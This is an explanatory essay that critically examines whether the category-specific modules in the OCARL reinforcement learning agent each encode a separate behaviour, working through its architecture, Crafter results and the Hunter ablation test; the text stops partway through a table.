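# Category-specific modules in reinforcement learning agents, and whether each one encodes a separate behaviour

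## Background: agents, objects and networks made of parts

Category-specific modules are small neural networks inside a reinforcement learning agent, each reserved for objects of one kind. For example, one network processes the features of cows and another those of zombies. In *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built such an agent, OCARL. They switched off two of its modules in turn and concluded that one encodes chasing and the other avoiding. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the modules compute and on what it takes for part of a network to encode a behaviour.

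### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The main difference from supervised learning is that the agent isn't given the correct actions, whereas a supervised program learns from examples labelled with the right answers.

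Yi and colleagues tested OCARL on two games, one of which is Hunter. The agent steers a hunter around a grid that contains walls, cows and zombies. Catching a cow or killing a zombie earns a reward of 1, and clearing the grid of both earns 5. If a zombie catches the hunter, the reward is −1 and the episode (one play of the game) ends.

At each step, the agent receives an observation, here an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and takes an action, such as moving or shooting. Its policy gives each possible action a probability based on the observation. For example, if a zombie is two squares to the left, a policy might give shooting a probability of 0.7, stepping right 0.2, and all other actions a combined 0.1.

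The return is the total reward over an episode. On a board with one cow and one zombie, a hunter that catches the cow, shoots the zombie and so earns the bonus has a return of 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. A hunter that catches the cow and then dies has a return of 0. So does a hunter that avoids everything until the game ends. These two hunters fail in very different ways but have the same return, which is a problem for any experiment that uses return to draw conclusions about behaviour.

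Value looks ahead. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that point on if it keeps to its policy. A hunter next to a cow is one step from the same reward whether or not a zombie stands behind the cow, but the values of the two positions differ. In training, most algorithms also count later rewards for less, using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

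Here $R$ is the reward at each step, $G_t$ is the discounted return from time $t$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $G_t$ over everything that may follow state $s$. Yi and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the reward for a cow that the hunter will catch on the twentieth step from now is multiplied by $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83.

Modern agents compute the policy and the value with a neural network, a function with many parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

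### Objects that behave alike

An agent cannot learn about every possible board separately, because there are too many. If eight creatures can each stand on any of 64 squares, and can share squares, there are $64^8$ arrangements, or roughly 280 trillion.

Object-oriented reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating the observation as a set of objects, sorting them into categories, and assuming that objects of one category behave alike. Experience with one cow then applies to every cow, wherever it stands and however many there are.

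An early version comes from Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, who worked on a strategy game with peasants, footmen and enemies. They approximated the value of a whole game state as a sum of contributions from single objects, and required all objects of a class to share one function. For Hunter the same idea would read

$$V(s) \approx \sum_{\text{cows } o} V_{\text{cow}}(s_o) + \sum_{\text{zombies } o} V_{\text{zombie}}(s_o)$$

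where $s_o$ is the state of object $o$. Two footmen have the same function but different inputs, so a dead footman contributes less than a living one. Once the class functions exist, they give a value for a battle of any size without new planning. The weak point is the sum. A cow with a zombie beside it is worth less than a cow alone, and a term that depends on the cow only cannot express that. Guestrin and colleagues therefore let a term depend on closely linked objects too, such as a footman together with the enemy it is fighting.

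Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, applied the assumption to how the environment works. Their example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with a passenger, a destination and 26 pieces of wall. A conventional learner has to discover separately at each location that driving into a wall achieves nothing. In their representation, the state is the union of the states of all objects, and rules apply to whole classes of objects. The rule that the action North changes nothing when a taxi touches a wall to its north therefore covers all 26 pieces of wall.

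Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz took the step from shared rules to separate policies in *Object Focused Q-learning for Autonomous Agents*. Their agent learns a separate Q-function for each class of object, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow from each action, given the state of the agent and of one object. With $m$ objects that can each be in $k$ states, ordinary Q-learning needs on the order of $k^m \log k^m$ samples, while each class function needs only about $k \log k$. The argument assumes that objects are independent of one another and that each produces its own reward.

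Separate functions don't settle which action to take when different objects favour different actions. Cobo and colleagues use the example of Space Invaders, where the player shoots descending enemies and dodges their bombs. If the agent follows whichever object has the highest value, it ignores the bombs, because some enemy always has a positive value and a bomb never does. They therefore estimated how badly things go if the agent acts at random near an object, and ruled out actions whose estimate fell below a threshold for that object's class. Hunter has the same problem whenever a cow stands next to a zombie.

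These systems attach different things to a category. Diuk and colleagues attach what happens to the objects, Guestrin and colleagues what the objects are worth, and Cobo and colleagues how the agent should act towards them. The word "behaviour" can refer to the first or the last of these. Yi and colleagues write in their introduction that objects of a category obey similar behaviour patterns, which describes how the cows and zombies themselves behave. In their results, the behaviour patterns are what the agent does, which is to chase and catch the cow and to avoid and shoot at the zombie. The second kind of pattern does not follow from the first, because even if all cows move in the same way, the best response to a cow may still depend on what is standing behind it. The disputed claim concerns the agent, so a behaviour pattern here means a regular way in which the agent acts towards something,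 such as closing the distance to it, described without reference to the reward it earns.

In the older work, a designer supplies the object categories, and *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) still takes them as prior knowledge. OCARL instead gets its categories by clustering small patches of the image.

### Built in parts, working in parts, behaving in parts

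A module is a part of a network that shares no parameters with the other parts. An ablation disables or replaces part of a trained network to see what changes. These two terms help separate three questions that people tend to conflate when discussing modular agents.

Reading a network's code is enough to tell whether it is built in parts, without running an experiment. OCARL, for example, has one small two-layer network per category.

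Whether the parts do different work depends on training. A cow module and a zombie module could learn to compute the same function, such as the direction and distance of any object given as input, and would then be interchangeable despite having separate parameters. Conversely, a network with no divisions in its code may develop regions that do different jobs. The degree to which a part does one sub-task and not others is usually called functional specialisation.

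It is harder to settle whether a part's work amounts to a behaviour. Suppose the cow module computes where the cows are, the zombie module computes where the zombies are, and each passes on its result in its own format. Suppose also that the rule "towards cows, away from zombies" is in later layers that both modules feed. (OCARL does have a final network common to all categories.) The modules then do different work. Disabling the zombie module ruins play against zombies because the later layers no longer receive the zombies' positions, even though the module never contained the rule for avoiding them. The loss of a behaviour when a module is disabled therefore doesn't show that the module encodes that behaviour.

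If avoidance were encoded only in the zombie module, an engineer could examine that module to learn how the agent avoids things, delete it to remove that behaviour, or install it in another agent that needs the skill. If the module only locates zombies, deleting it makes the agent walk into them, and installing it elsewhere transfers no skill. *Plug and Play, Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also aims for reuse. It criticises earlier object-based systems for relying on a single model of how everything in the environment changes, because the entire model must then be retrained to add a new class of object.

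Yi and colleagues also argue that separate networks are easier to train and more likely to handle unfamiliar combinations of objects, because each has a simpler task than a universal network would. That may well be right, but it would not show where any behaviour is encoded, since modules that only locate objects could bring the same benefit.

### What object-centric agents look like now

Current agents rarely have networks reserved for one category of object. The typical object-centric agent of 2025 and 2026 divides the image into slots, vectors that are each meant to describe one object, and runs every slot through the same network, usually a transformer, in which each slot draws information from the others through learned weights. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) uses one transformer backbone for all slots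 and adds a learned score between 0 and 1 for each object's relevance to the decision. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) uses one transformer for the policy and another for the value, but each takes all the objects as input. Its survey of earlier agents lists OCARL only as one that applies a transformer to object representations, and omits its category networks.

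Robotics follows the same pattern. The policy in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation ?* (2025) has a single transformer trunk for all slots, and *Slot-MPC* (2026) maps objects and actions into one shared space before a transformer predicts what comes next. *OA-WAM* (2026) proves that shuffling the slots leaves the robot's action unchanged if the same layers process every slot and a few further conditions hold. This matters because slots often arrive in no fixed order. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents whose encoders lack this kind of symmetry fail when the objects are shuffled. It obtains the symmetry with a transformer that averages over the set.

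However, an agent can ignore the order of its objects without using one network for all of them. It can send each object to a network for that object's category and then pool the results, because the category does not depend on the object's place in the list. This routing needs a reliable category label, which slots do not include. A shared network can still treat cows and zombies differently, because each slot also encodes what its object looks like.

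Several of these systems are divided into parts by something other than object category. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) describes its components as modular. They are separate models for predicting the next state, the reward, the value and the policy, and each applies the same functions to every object. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds reusable policies around interactions between objects, such as a robot arm with a kettle and then the kettle with a stove, and shares its encoding parameters across all slots.

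The closest thing to an exception is the game-playing agent in *AXIOM* (2025), which models each object's motion as a set of simple linear pieces. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) explains that one component infers each object's type from its features so that the agent can predict how the object will move. The agent does not use the type to select a separate policy network for dealing with that object.

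## How a network is assigned to each object category

Before the OCARL agent learns to play, a separate program finds the objects in a collection of images and sorts them into categories by appearance. During play, the same program labels each part of the current image without using reward, and the label determines which module processes that part.

The agent divides its image into a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and routing happens cell by cell.

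### Finding objects and sorting them

OCARL finds objects with *SPACE* (Lin, Wu et al., 2020), which learns by compressing images and rebuilding them, so it needs no labels. SPACE divides each image into a grid of cells, each of which can account for at most one object. For each cell, it records whether an object is present, along with the object's position, size and appearance. To rebuild the image, SPACE draws each object in its place and fills in the rest from separate background components. The training images came from an agent that acted at random for 100,000 steps in Hunter, with four zombies and four cows on the board, and in Crafter, a more complex survival game.

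SPACE puts boxes around objects but does not sort the objects into categories. To do that, Yi and colleagues cut out the image patch inside each box and keep the patches that very probably contain an object. They reduce each patch to a few numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the patches differ most. They then group the patches into $C$ clusters with k-means, which places $C$ centres among the patches and assigns each patch to the nearest one. The designer chooses $C$, which is 4 for Hunter and 8 for Crafter.

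The procedure clusters the patches themselves and ignores SPACE's own descriptions of what the objects look like. *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (2022) reports that those descriptions are of limited use for classifying objects in Atari games, because SPACE optimises them only for rebuilding the image. Using patches avoids that problem, but it still groups objects by looks alone, without checking that objects with the same label call for the same treatment. This is harmless in Hunter, where the cows look alike and are all worth catching.

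The full label of a cell is a list of $C+1$ numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The first position stands for "no object here", so empty cells get a label too. Hunter therefore has five modules: one each for the hunter, cows, zombies and walls, and a background module for empty cells. Crafter has nine modules.

### From the image to the modules

The agent's view of the game comes from its own convolutional encoder, not from SPACE's output. The encoder turns the raw image into 32 numbers, or features, for each cell. Each layer combines neighbouring positions, so a cell's features also reflect what surrounds it.

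Yi and colleagues push category information into these features with an additional training signal. A small network tries to predict each cell's label from the cell's features, and its errors count towards the total loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L_{total} = L_{RL} + \lambda_{cat} L_{cat}$$

$L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss from PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. $L_{cat}$ is the error in predicting the labels, summed over all cells, and its weight $\lambda_{cat}$ is set to 0.01. Because the encoder works from the raw image, an object that SPACE misses can still affect the agent's decisions. The encoder would still learn from reward even if SPACE found nothing.

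The agent then adds each cell's coordinates to its features. Call the result $\hat{\mathbf{Z}}$, a table with 64 rows, one per cell, and $F = 32$ columns. A self-attention step lets information pass between the rows:

$$\hat{\mathbf{Q}} = \text{softmax}\big(\hat{\mathbf{Z}}\mathbf{W}_q(\hat{\mathbf{Z}}\mathbf{W}_k)^{T}\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{Z}}\mathbf{W}_v$$

$\mathbf{W}_q$, $\mathbf{W}_k$ and $\mathbf{W}_v$ are trainable matrices. The first two determine how relevant the cells are to one another, and the softmax converts these relevance scores into weights that sum to 1. Each row of $\hat{\mathbf{Q}}$ is then a weighted average of information from all 64 cells. Yi and colleagues give the example of a door that an agent can open only if a key exists somewhere else. In Hunter, this step could add information about the hunter's position to a zombie's row, or about a zombie's position to a cow's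 row.

Joining the two tables side by side gives $\tilde{\mathbf{Z}}$, which has 64 numbers for each cell. Attention computes 32 of them from the whole board, and the other 32 are the cell's own. The modules take all 64 as input.

### Routing, pooling and the shared head

The routing equation is

$$\mathbf{Z}^{out}_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{C+1} f_c(\tilde{\mathbf{Z}}_{ij})\,\hat{z}^{cat}_{ij,c}$$

Here, $\tilde{\mathbf{Z}}_{ij}$ is the list of 64 numbers for the grid cell in row $i$ and column $j$, $f_c$ is the module for category $c$, and $\hat{z}^{cat}_{ij,c}$ is the entry for that category in the cell's label. The output $\mathbf{Z}^{out}_{ij}$ is a list of 32 numbers. Since the label has a single 1, all terms of the sum but one are zero, so for a cow cell, $\mathbf{Z}^{out}_{ij} = f_{cow}(\tilde{\mathbf{Z}}_{ij})$.

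Each two-layer module has a hidden size of 64 and roughly 6,000 parameters. During training, a cell labelled "cow" can update the cow module but not the zombie module, because the zombie module's output for that cell is multiplied by zero. The labels therefore fix the routing, whereas other modular agents learn it along with the task.

The output equation is

$$\text{action probabilities, value} = f_{ac}\Big(\max_{i,j}\big(\mathbf{Z}^{out} + \hat{\mathbf{Z}}\big)\Big)$$

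The agent adds each cell's own features, $\hat{\mathbf{Z}}$, to the module's output. This residual connection means that a module only has to compute a correction to the features. The agent then takes the maximum of each of the 32 features across all cells. For example, if the largest value of feature 7 on the board is 2.4, the agent keeps only 2.4 for that feature. This reduces the 64 rows to a single list of 32 numbers, which the shared head, $f_{ac}$, turns into a probability for each action and an estimate of the value.

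### An example with one cow and one zombie

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are only three features instead of 32, and leave the empty cells aside for now.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow cell, own features | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Output of the cow module | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cow cell, sum | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Zombie cell, own features | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
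| Output of the zombie module | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Zombie cell, sum | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Maximum over both cells | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The head receives (1.1, 1.3, 0.7). Feature 1 comes from the cow and the other two from the zombie, but the list doesn't show this. Feature 2 can indicate a zombie only if training has made zombie cells, and few others, produce high values for it.

If the zombie is removed from the board, the head receives the cow's sum, (1.1, 0.0, 0.3). In the real network, the cow's numbers would probably change too, because attention had mixed some of the zombie's features into the cow module's input. For example, the cow module's output for feature 1 might rise from 0.6 to 0.8, even though the module itself is unchanged.

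In the final case, the zombie is back but its module is switched off and outputs zero. The residual connection still carries the zombie cell's own features, (0.1, 0.4, 0.6), into the maximum. The head receives (1.1, 0.4, 0.6), which differs from what it receives when there is no zombie. A head that shoots whenever feature 2 exceeds 0.3 would still shoot, but one with a threshold of 1 would not. Yi and colleagues disable a module by replacing it with the background module, which adds some other output instead of zero, but the zombie's own features still pass through.

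However, the residual connection doesn't guarantee that the zombie's features have any effect. Suppose an empty cell has a sum of (0.2, 0.5, 0.7). With the zombie module off, the maximum is then (1.1, 0.5, 0.7) whether or not the zombie is there, so the head cannot distinguish the two boards. With the module on, the zombie still raises feature 2 to 1.3. The equations don't determine which of these cases is closer to a trained OCARL agent, because that depends on the agent's parameters.

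### What a category has to itself

The only private part of a category is its module.

| Part of OCARL | Shared or private | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| SPACE and clustering | Shared | The label of each cell |
| Convolutional encoder | Shared | The features of each cell |
| Self-attention | Shared | Information from other cells |
| Category module | Private to one category | A correction to the features of that category's cells |
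| Background module | Private to cells without an object | The same for those cells |
| Residual connection | Shared | A path around the modules |
| Max pooling | Shared | One list of features for the whole board |
| Head | Shared | Action probabilities and value |

Every module passes its output to the same head, and no module produces an action itself. The cow module, for example, outputs 32 numbers that have no meaning without the head.

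Information about a zombie can also reach the head without passing through the zombie module. Besides the residual connection, attention can bring a zombie's features into the rows of cows, walls and empty cells, and so into the modules for those cells. This path depends on modules because the residual connection doesn't include the output of attention. The convolutional encoder may also leave traces of a zombie in the features of neighbouring cells.

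The hunter also has its own module. To flee from a zombie, the agent has to combine the zombie's position with the hunter's. The architecture allows it to do this in the zombie module if attention supplies the hunter's position, in the hunter module if attention supplies the zombie's, or in the head. Yi and colleagues disabled only the cow and zombie modules, not the hunter's.

### Results in Crafter

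Yi and colleagues also tested OCARL in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Hafner (2021) introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* to test many abilities in a single game. The player has to find food and water, sleep somewhere safe, fight zombies and skeletons, and make tools. There are 22 achievements, such as eating a cow or making a stone pickaxe. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, a reward of 0.1 for each health point it regains, and a penalty of 0.1 for each one it loses.

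Hafner defines a score that gives extra weight to rare successes:

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds raises the sum by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Going from 90% to 95% on wood raises it by only 0.05.

Yi and colleagues published their results at NeurIPS in 2022. After 25 million training steps, OCARL scored 12.31, averaged over 12 seeds (training runs that start from different random numbers). They compared it with two earlier agents that they reimplemented. RRL, which uses attention between cells and then a single network for all of them, scored 4.22. SMORL, whose only input from the game is the objects that SPACE finds, scored 3.94. The returns were 8.14 for OCARL, 3.58 for RRL and 3.48 for SMORL.

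The rates for single achievements show where the difference comes from:

| Achievement | OCARL | SMORL | RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat cow | 67.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Defeat zombie | 51.4% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 86.1% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
| Collect stone | 46.1% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Collect coal | 9.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Collect sapling | 89.7% | 93.4% | 89.9% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

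OCARL did far better than the other two agents with cows, zombies and the first tools. It had no advantage in collecting saplings, which all three could do, and none ever collected iron.

These results don't isolate the effect of the modules, because OCARL has both the category loss and the category modules, while RRL has neither. OCARL also differs from SMORL in a third way, because SMORL has no access to anything that SPACE fails to detect, which is a good deal in Crafter. Yi and colleagues trained versions without the modules or without the category loss, but only in Hunter.

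The baselines were also weak. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that PPO with an ordinary convolutional network and no category modules scored 15.60 after 1 million steps. That is higher than OCARL's score, with a twenty-fifth of the training. The comparison favours OCARL, because Yi and colleagues measured success over the last million steps, when the agent was at its best, while the 2023 figure covers all of training, including the early episodes. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, reached 27.91 in a near-replica of Crafter, also after 1 million steps. Their agent learns to predict how the game will continue and trains partly on its own predictions. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) has since improved the same predictive model,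 including on a harder version of the game. So category modules are not necessary for playing Crafter well, although they may have helped the agent that Yi and colleagues built.

### When objects are missed or mislabelled

In Hunter, the clustering put every object in the correct category. To test what happens when object discovery fails, Yi and colleagues hid each discovered object with probability $p$ by marking its cell as empty. They trained agents in Hunter this way for 5 million steps with 6 seeds. The background module processed any hidden cow, and the category loss trained the encoder to classify its cell as empty.

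Performance fell as $p$ rose but generally stayed above that of RRL. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which still receives the raw image and can pick up what SPACE missed. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the background module learned to handle cows and zombies because it received so many of them. The test can't distinguish the two because hiding an object changes both the category loss and the routing.

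Yi and colleagues note that with $p = 1$, when every object is hidden, all cells pass through the background module and OCARL becomes a single universal network. They call this agent exactly equal to RRL, although their appendix describes RRL's architecture as very similar but different. Because the labels determine which module receives each cell, four of Hunter's five modules would still exist in the code but would never receive one.

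Such errors occurred in Crafter even though nothing was deliberately hidden. Yi and colleagues used 8 clusters for the game's 18 kinds of object and terrain, so some kinds had to share a cluster or go without one. They report that at least two clusters mixed several kinds. A single module has to process every kind in a mixed cluster. It may still treat them differently, as any shared network can, but its category no longer indicates what it does.

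SPACE also missed some kinds of object entirely. Yi and colleagues show six examples and suggest two causes, one of which is rarity. The images came from an agent that acted at random, and such an agent rarely gets far. On average, an image contained 46.5 squares of grass and about 0.5 cows, but a diamond appeared only once in 400 images. Furnaces never appeared, so no cluster could form for them.

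The other cause is that SPACE may treat an object as background. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the line between foreground and background is ambiguous. Foreground usually means the local, moving parts of a scene, but a key that lies still is important too. In their tests, SPACE tended to treat such objects as foreground, which they attribute partly to the limited capacity of its background components. In Crafter, however, SPACE misclassified the player as background because the player is always at the centre of the image. In Hunter, the character that the agent controls has its own category and module. Whether the agent's own character gets a module therefore depends on incidental details such as how the camera moves.

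The grid may cause further misses. Crafter shows nine squares of its world from left to right, but OCARL's grid has only eight columns of cells, so at least one column must contain the centres of two neighbouring squares. If a cow and a zombie stand on those squares, one cell may have to represent both, but it can hold only one object and one label.

Clustering could also split one kind of object into two categories. Crafter darkens the image and adds noise at night, so a cow at night might end up in a different cluster from a cow by day. Yi and colleagues don't report such a split, but it would defeat the purpose of categories, because neither module could use what the other had learned about cows.

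Dedieu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by sorting patches differently. They cut the image along the game's grid squares and compare each patch with a stored list, adding it if no stored patch is close enough. A furnace would get its own entry when it first appeared, even late in training. Replacing a more conventional method with this one raised their agent's reward from 58.92% to 64.96% of the maximum. However, if objects vary in appearance, a single kind may have many entries, and the list can grow long. That is tolerable for Dedieu and colleagues, who use the entries as input to a predictive model, but it would be a serious problem for an agent that needs a separate module for every entry.

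Mixed categories matter more than missed ones when judging what a module encodes. If zombies and skeletons shared a cluster in Crafter, disabling their module could harm the agent's play against both, and we would learn little about either from the result. Yi and colleagues ran their disabling test in Hunter only, where each category module receives a single kind of object.

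## The ablation test on chasing cows and avoiding zombies

Hunter comes in versions that differ only in which creatures are on the board. Hunter-Z4C4 has four zombies and four cows, Hunter-Z4C0 has four zombies and no cows, and Hunter-Z0C4 has four cows and no zombies. Yi and colleagues trained agents on Hunter-Z4C4, disabled one module at a time, and measured the agents' return on the other two versions.

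The bonus for clearing the board has a large effect on these returns. A hunter earns 1 for each creature it deals with and another 5 for dealing with all four, so the highest possible return is 9. A hunter that deals with only three has a return of at most 3, so the last creature adds six times as much to the return as any of the others.

### The test and its results

The ablation test followed an experiment on unfamiliar combinations of objects. Yi and colleagues trained agents on boards with either four cows or four zombies, but never both. These agents could still play the mixed game, while a version with one universal network in place of the category modules almost completely failed. Yi and colleagues concluded that the modules were crucial, and then set out to show what each one had learned.

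For this they trained 12 agents on Hunter-Z4C4, each from a different seed. To disable a module, they put the background module in its place, so that zombie cells, for example, went through the network for empty cells. These are the mean returns, with standard deviations over the 12 seeds:

| Board | Intact agent | Zombie module disabled | Cow module disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four zombies, no cows | 8.27 ± 1.77 | 1.17 ± 1.16 | 8.32 ± 1.46 |
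| Four cows, no zombies | 8.29 ± 1.41 | 8.13 ± 1.78 | 4.90 ± 1.77 |

The argument that Yi and colleagues build on this table has five steps:

1. An agent that has mastered chasing and catching does better with cows only, and an agent that has mastered avoiding and shooting does better with zombies only. The return on each board therefore indicates whether the agent has the matching behaviour pattern.
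2. Disabling the zombie module hardly changes the return with cows only (8.29 to 8.13), so the zombie module has nothing to do with chasing cows.
3. Disabling the zombie module greatly lowers the return with zombies only (8.27 to 1.17), so this module corresponds to avoiding and shooting.
4. The cow module shows the same picture in reverse.
5. Therefore the cow module encodes chasing and catching, and the zombie module encodes avoiding and shooting.

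They go on to conclude that each module encodes a behaviour pattern specific to its category, although they tested only two of the five.

### Two of the four comparisons could not have come out differently

Step 2 holds for any agent with this architecture, whatever its modules have learned. On a board without zombies, no cell has the label "zombie", so the zombie entry in every cell's label is 0. The routing equation then becomes

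$$\mathbf{Z}^{out}_{ij} = \sum_{c \neq zombie} f_c(\tilde{\mathbf{Z}}_{ij})\,\hat{z}^{cat}_{ij,c} \; + \; f_{zombie}(\tilde{\mathbf{Z}}_{ij}) \cdot 0$$

Replacing $f_{zombie}$ with the background module affects only the last term, which remains zero. Each cell's output is unchanged, so the shared head receives the same 32 numbers and produces the same action probabilities in every position. Attention can't introduce a difference, because it is applied before the modules receive their input. The damaged and intact agents therefore have equal expected returns. The same derivation applies to the cow module on a board without cows.

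By design, the zombie module is idle when there are no zombies, so disabling it cannot change the return with cows only. This would be true even if training had made the cow and zombie modules exact copies of each other, or if the agent had random parameters and had never learned to chase anything. The two unchanged returns are therefore no evidence that the zombie module plays no part in chasing. It might still affect how the hunter chases cows while zombies are nearby, but the test includes no board with both.

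The derivation assumes that the labels are correct. If the agent sometimes mistook a cow for a zombie, the zombie module would process some cows even on a board with no zombies. But Yi and colleagues report perfect categories in Hunter, and the layout of the game makes this plausible. *Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also uses Hunter and explains that the screen has 8 by 8 tiles with exactly one object in each. OCARL's grid has the same dimensions, so a cow and a zombie never have to share a cell.

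The derivation also assumes that no zombie appears after the episode begins. Yi and colleagues define each version of Hunter by the creatures it spawns at the start of an episode, which suggests that none appear later but does not rule it out. There is some reason for doubt because Hunter takes its pictures from Crafter, which adds creatures during play. Crafter's published code (Hafner, 2021) may add or remove zombies, skeletons and cows in each region of the map every ten steps, with more zombies when it is dark.

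However, the returns are evidence against zombies appearing later on Hunter's board of cows. Agents without a working zombie module lost most of their return on a board with four zombies. If zombies had kept appearing on the board of cows, the same damage should have lowered the return there too.

That return did fall slightly, by 0.16. If we treat the two sets of 12 results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

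$$\sqrt{\frac{1.41^2 + 1.78^2}{12}} \approx 0.66$$

so the gap is about a quarter of one standard error. On the board of zombies, disabling the cow module changed the return by only 0.05, and upwards. The independence assumption is rough, since the same 12 agents produced both sets. But if the derivation is right, both gaps come entirely from chance, such as where the creatures started and how they moved. The two comparisons then have a different use, as repeated measurements of unchanged agents. They give a rough idea of how far the average moves when nothing about the agent has changed.

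### What the two drops measure

The other two comparisons do depend on what the agents learned. When only zombies were present, disabling the zombie module lowered the return by 7.10, or 86%. When only cows were present, disabling the cow module lowered the return by 3.39, or 41%. By the same formula, the first drop is more than 11 standard errors and the second about 5, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

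The percentages are hard to compare because the worst possible return is 0 with cows only and −1 with zombies only. A return of −1 means that a zombie caught the hunter before the hunter killed any zombies. Measured from −1, the loss with zombies only is 77%.

The bonus distorts the percentages more. On a board of cows, an episode has a return of 9 if the hunter clears the board and between 0 and 3 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the hunter clears the board. A mean return of 4.90 then requires

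$$9p \;\le\; 4.90 \;\le\; 9p + 3(1-p)$$

which puts $p$ between 0.32 and 0.54. The mean number of cows caught is the return without the bonuses, $4.90 - 5p$, and so lies between 2.2 and 3.3. The same arithmetic for the intact agents gives a clearance rate of 88 to 92% and an average of 3.7 to 3.9 cows.

With the cow module disabled, the hunters still caught more than half of the cows and cleared the board in at least about a third of episodes. In the mildest case consistent with the numbers, the catch fell by only about 10%, from 3.7 cows to 3.3, but return fell by 41% because of the bonus. This counts against the claim that the cow module encodes chasing. If the whole behaviour were in that module, a hunter without it should catch cows only by accident.

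For zombies the return reveals even less, because the hunter can be good or bad at two things, escaping and shooting. Three invented agents illustrate this:

| Agent | Zombies killed per episode | Episodes ending in death | Boards cleared | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots fairly well but always dies | 2.17 | 100% | 0% | 1.17 |
| Always escapes but seldom shoots | 1.17 | 0% | 0% | 1.17 |
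| Clears the board or dies at once | 0.87 | 78% | 22% | 1.17 |

All three agents match the result for the disabled zombie module. The second avoids zombies perfectly and is worse only at shooting. Yi and colleagues treat "avoid & shoot" as one behaviour pattern, so their conclusion covers both avoiding and shooting, but a return of 1.17 does not show that the agents lost both.

This weakens the first step of their argument. We can reasonably infer from a return of 8.27 that an agent can handle zombies, but we can't infer from a low return that it has lost a particular behaviour. The averages may also hide differences between the 12 agents, since Yi and colleagues don't give results for individual seeds.

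### Why the cow module mattered less

One possible reason for the difference between the two drops is that a hunter that overlooks a zombie may die and lose everything it could still have earned, including the bonus, whereas it can catch an overlooked cow later. The way the creatures move could add to the difference. In Crafter's code, a zombie within eight squares of the player tries to step closer about nine times out of ten, while a cow takes a random step about half the time. If Hunter's creatures follow similar rules, zombies will approach a hunter that ignores them, but cows won't seek it out.

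The 2023 study makes another explanation less likely, that a hunter can catch harmless cows just by wandering around. Yi and colleagues counted informative interactions, meaning encounters that help reveal what kind of thing an object is, on a board with one zombie and one cow. A hunter that acted at random had 0.12 of them per episode, and a trained hunter had 0.08 when the pictures of all the objects were replaced with unfamiliar ones. A board with four cows offers more chances, but two or three cows per episode is far more than a tenth of an encounter. The comparison is not exact, because the episodes may differ in length, and a trained hunter that recognises nothing on the board is worse off than one that has lost a single module.

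It seems more likely that the damaged agents still detected the cows and chased them, though less well. Information about a cow can still reach the head through the residual connection, or through attention and the intact hunter module. Chasing would then depend on both the cow module and other parts of the network.

This does not explain why the same routes helped so little against zombies. Shooting may need more precise information than walking up to a cow. The replacement itself may also have done more harm in zombie cells than in cow cells.

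### What takes the module's place

When an experimenter disables a module, each affected cell still contributes 32 numbers to the maximum over the board, so the effect of the ablation depends on what those numbers are.

When Yi and colleagues ablate the zombie module, the background module processes the zombie's cell instead. It still receives the zombie's features, but it was trained on empty cells, so nothing in training determined how it responds to a zombie. Its output might resemble the output for an empty cell, or it might be extreme.

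The head receives only the largest value of each feature, so an extreme output has wide effects. Suppose that feature 1 is normally highest in cow cells, where it reaches about 1.1, and that the background module's response to a zombie pushes it to 3.0. The head then receives a value that did not occur in training, and the hunter might chase a cow that does not exist. The return would fall because of this extreme output, regardless of what the zombie module had learned. The agents that Yi and colleagues trained with hidden objects would be a useful comparison, because their background modules had processed many cows and zombies and the same replacement would probably harm them less.

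There are at least three alternatives to the background module:

| Replacement for the zombie module's output | What reaches the maximum from a zombie cell | Risk of unfamiliar input to the head |
|---|---|---|
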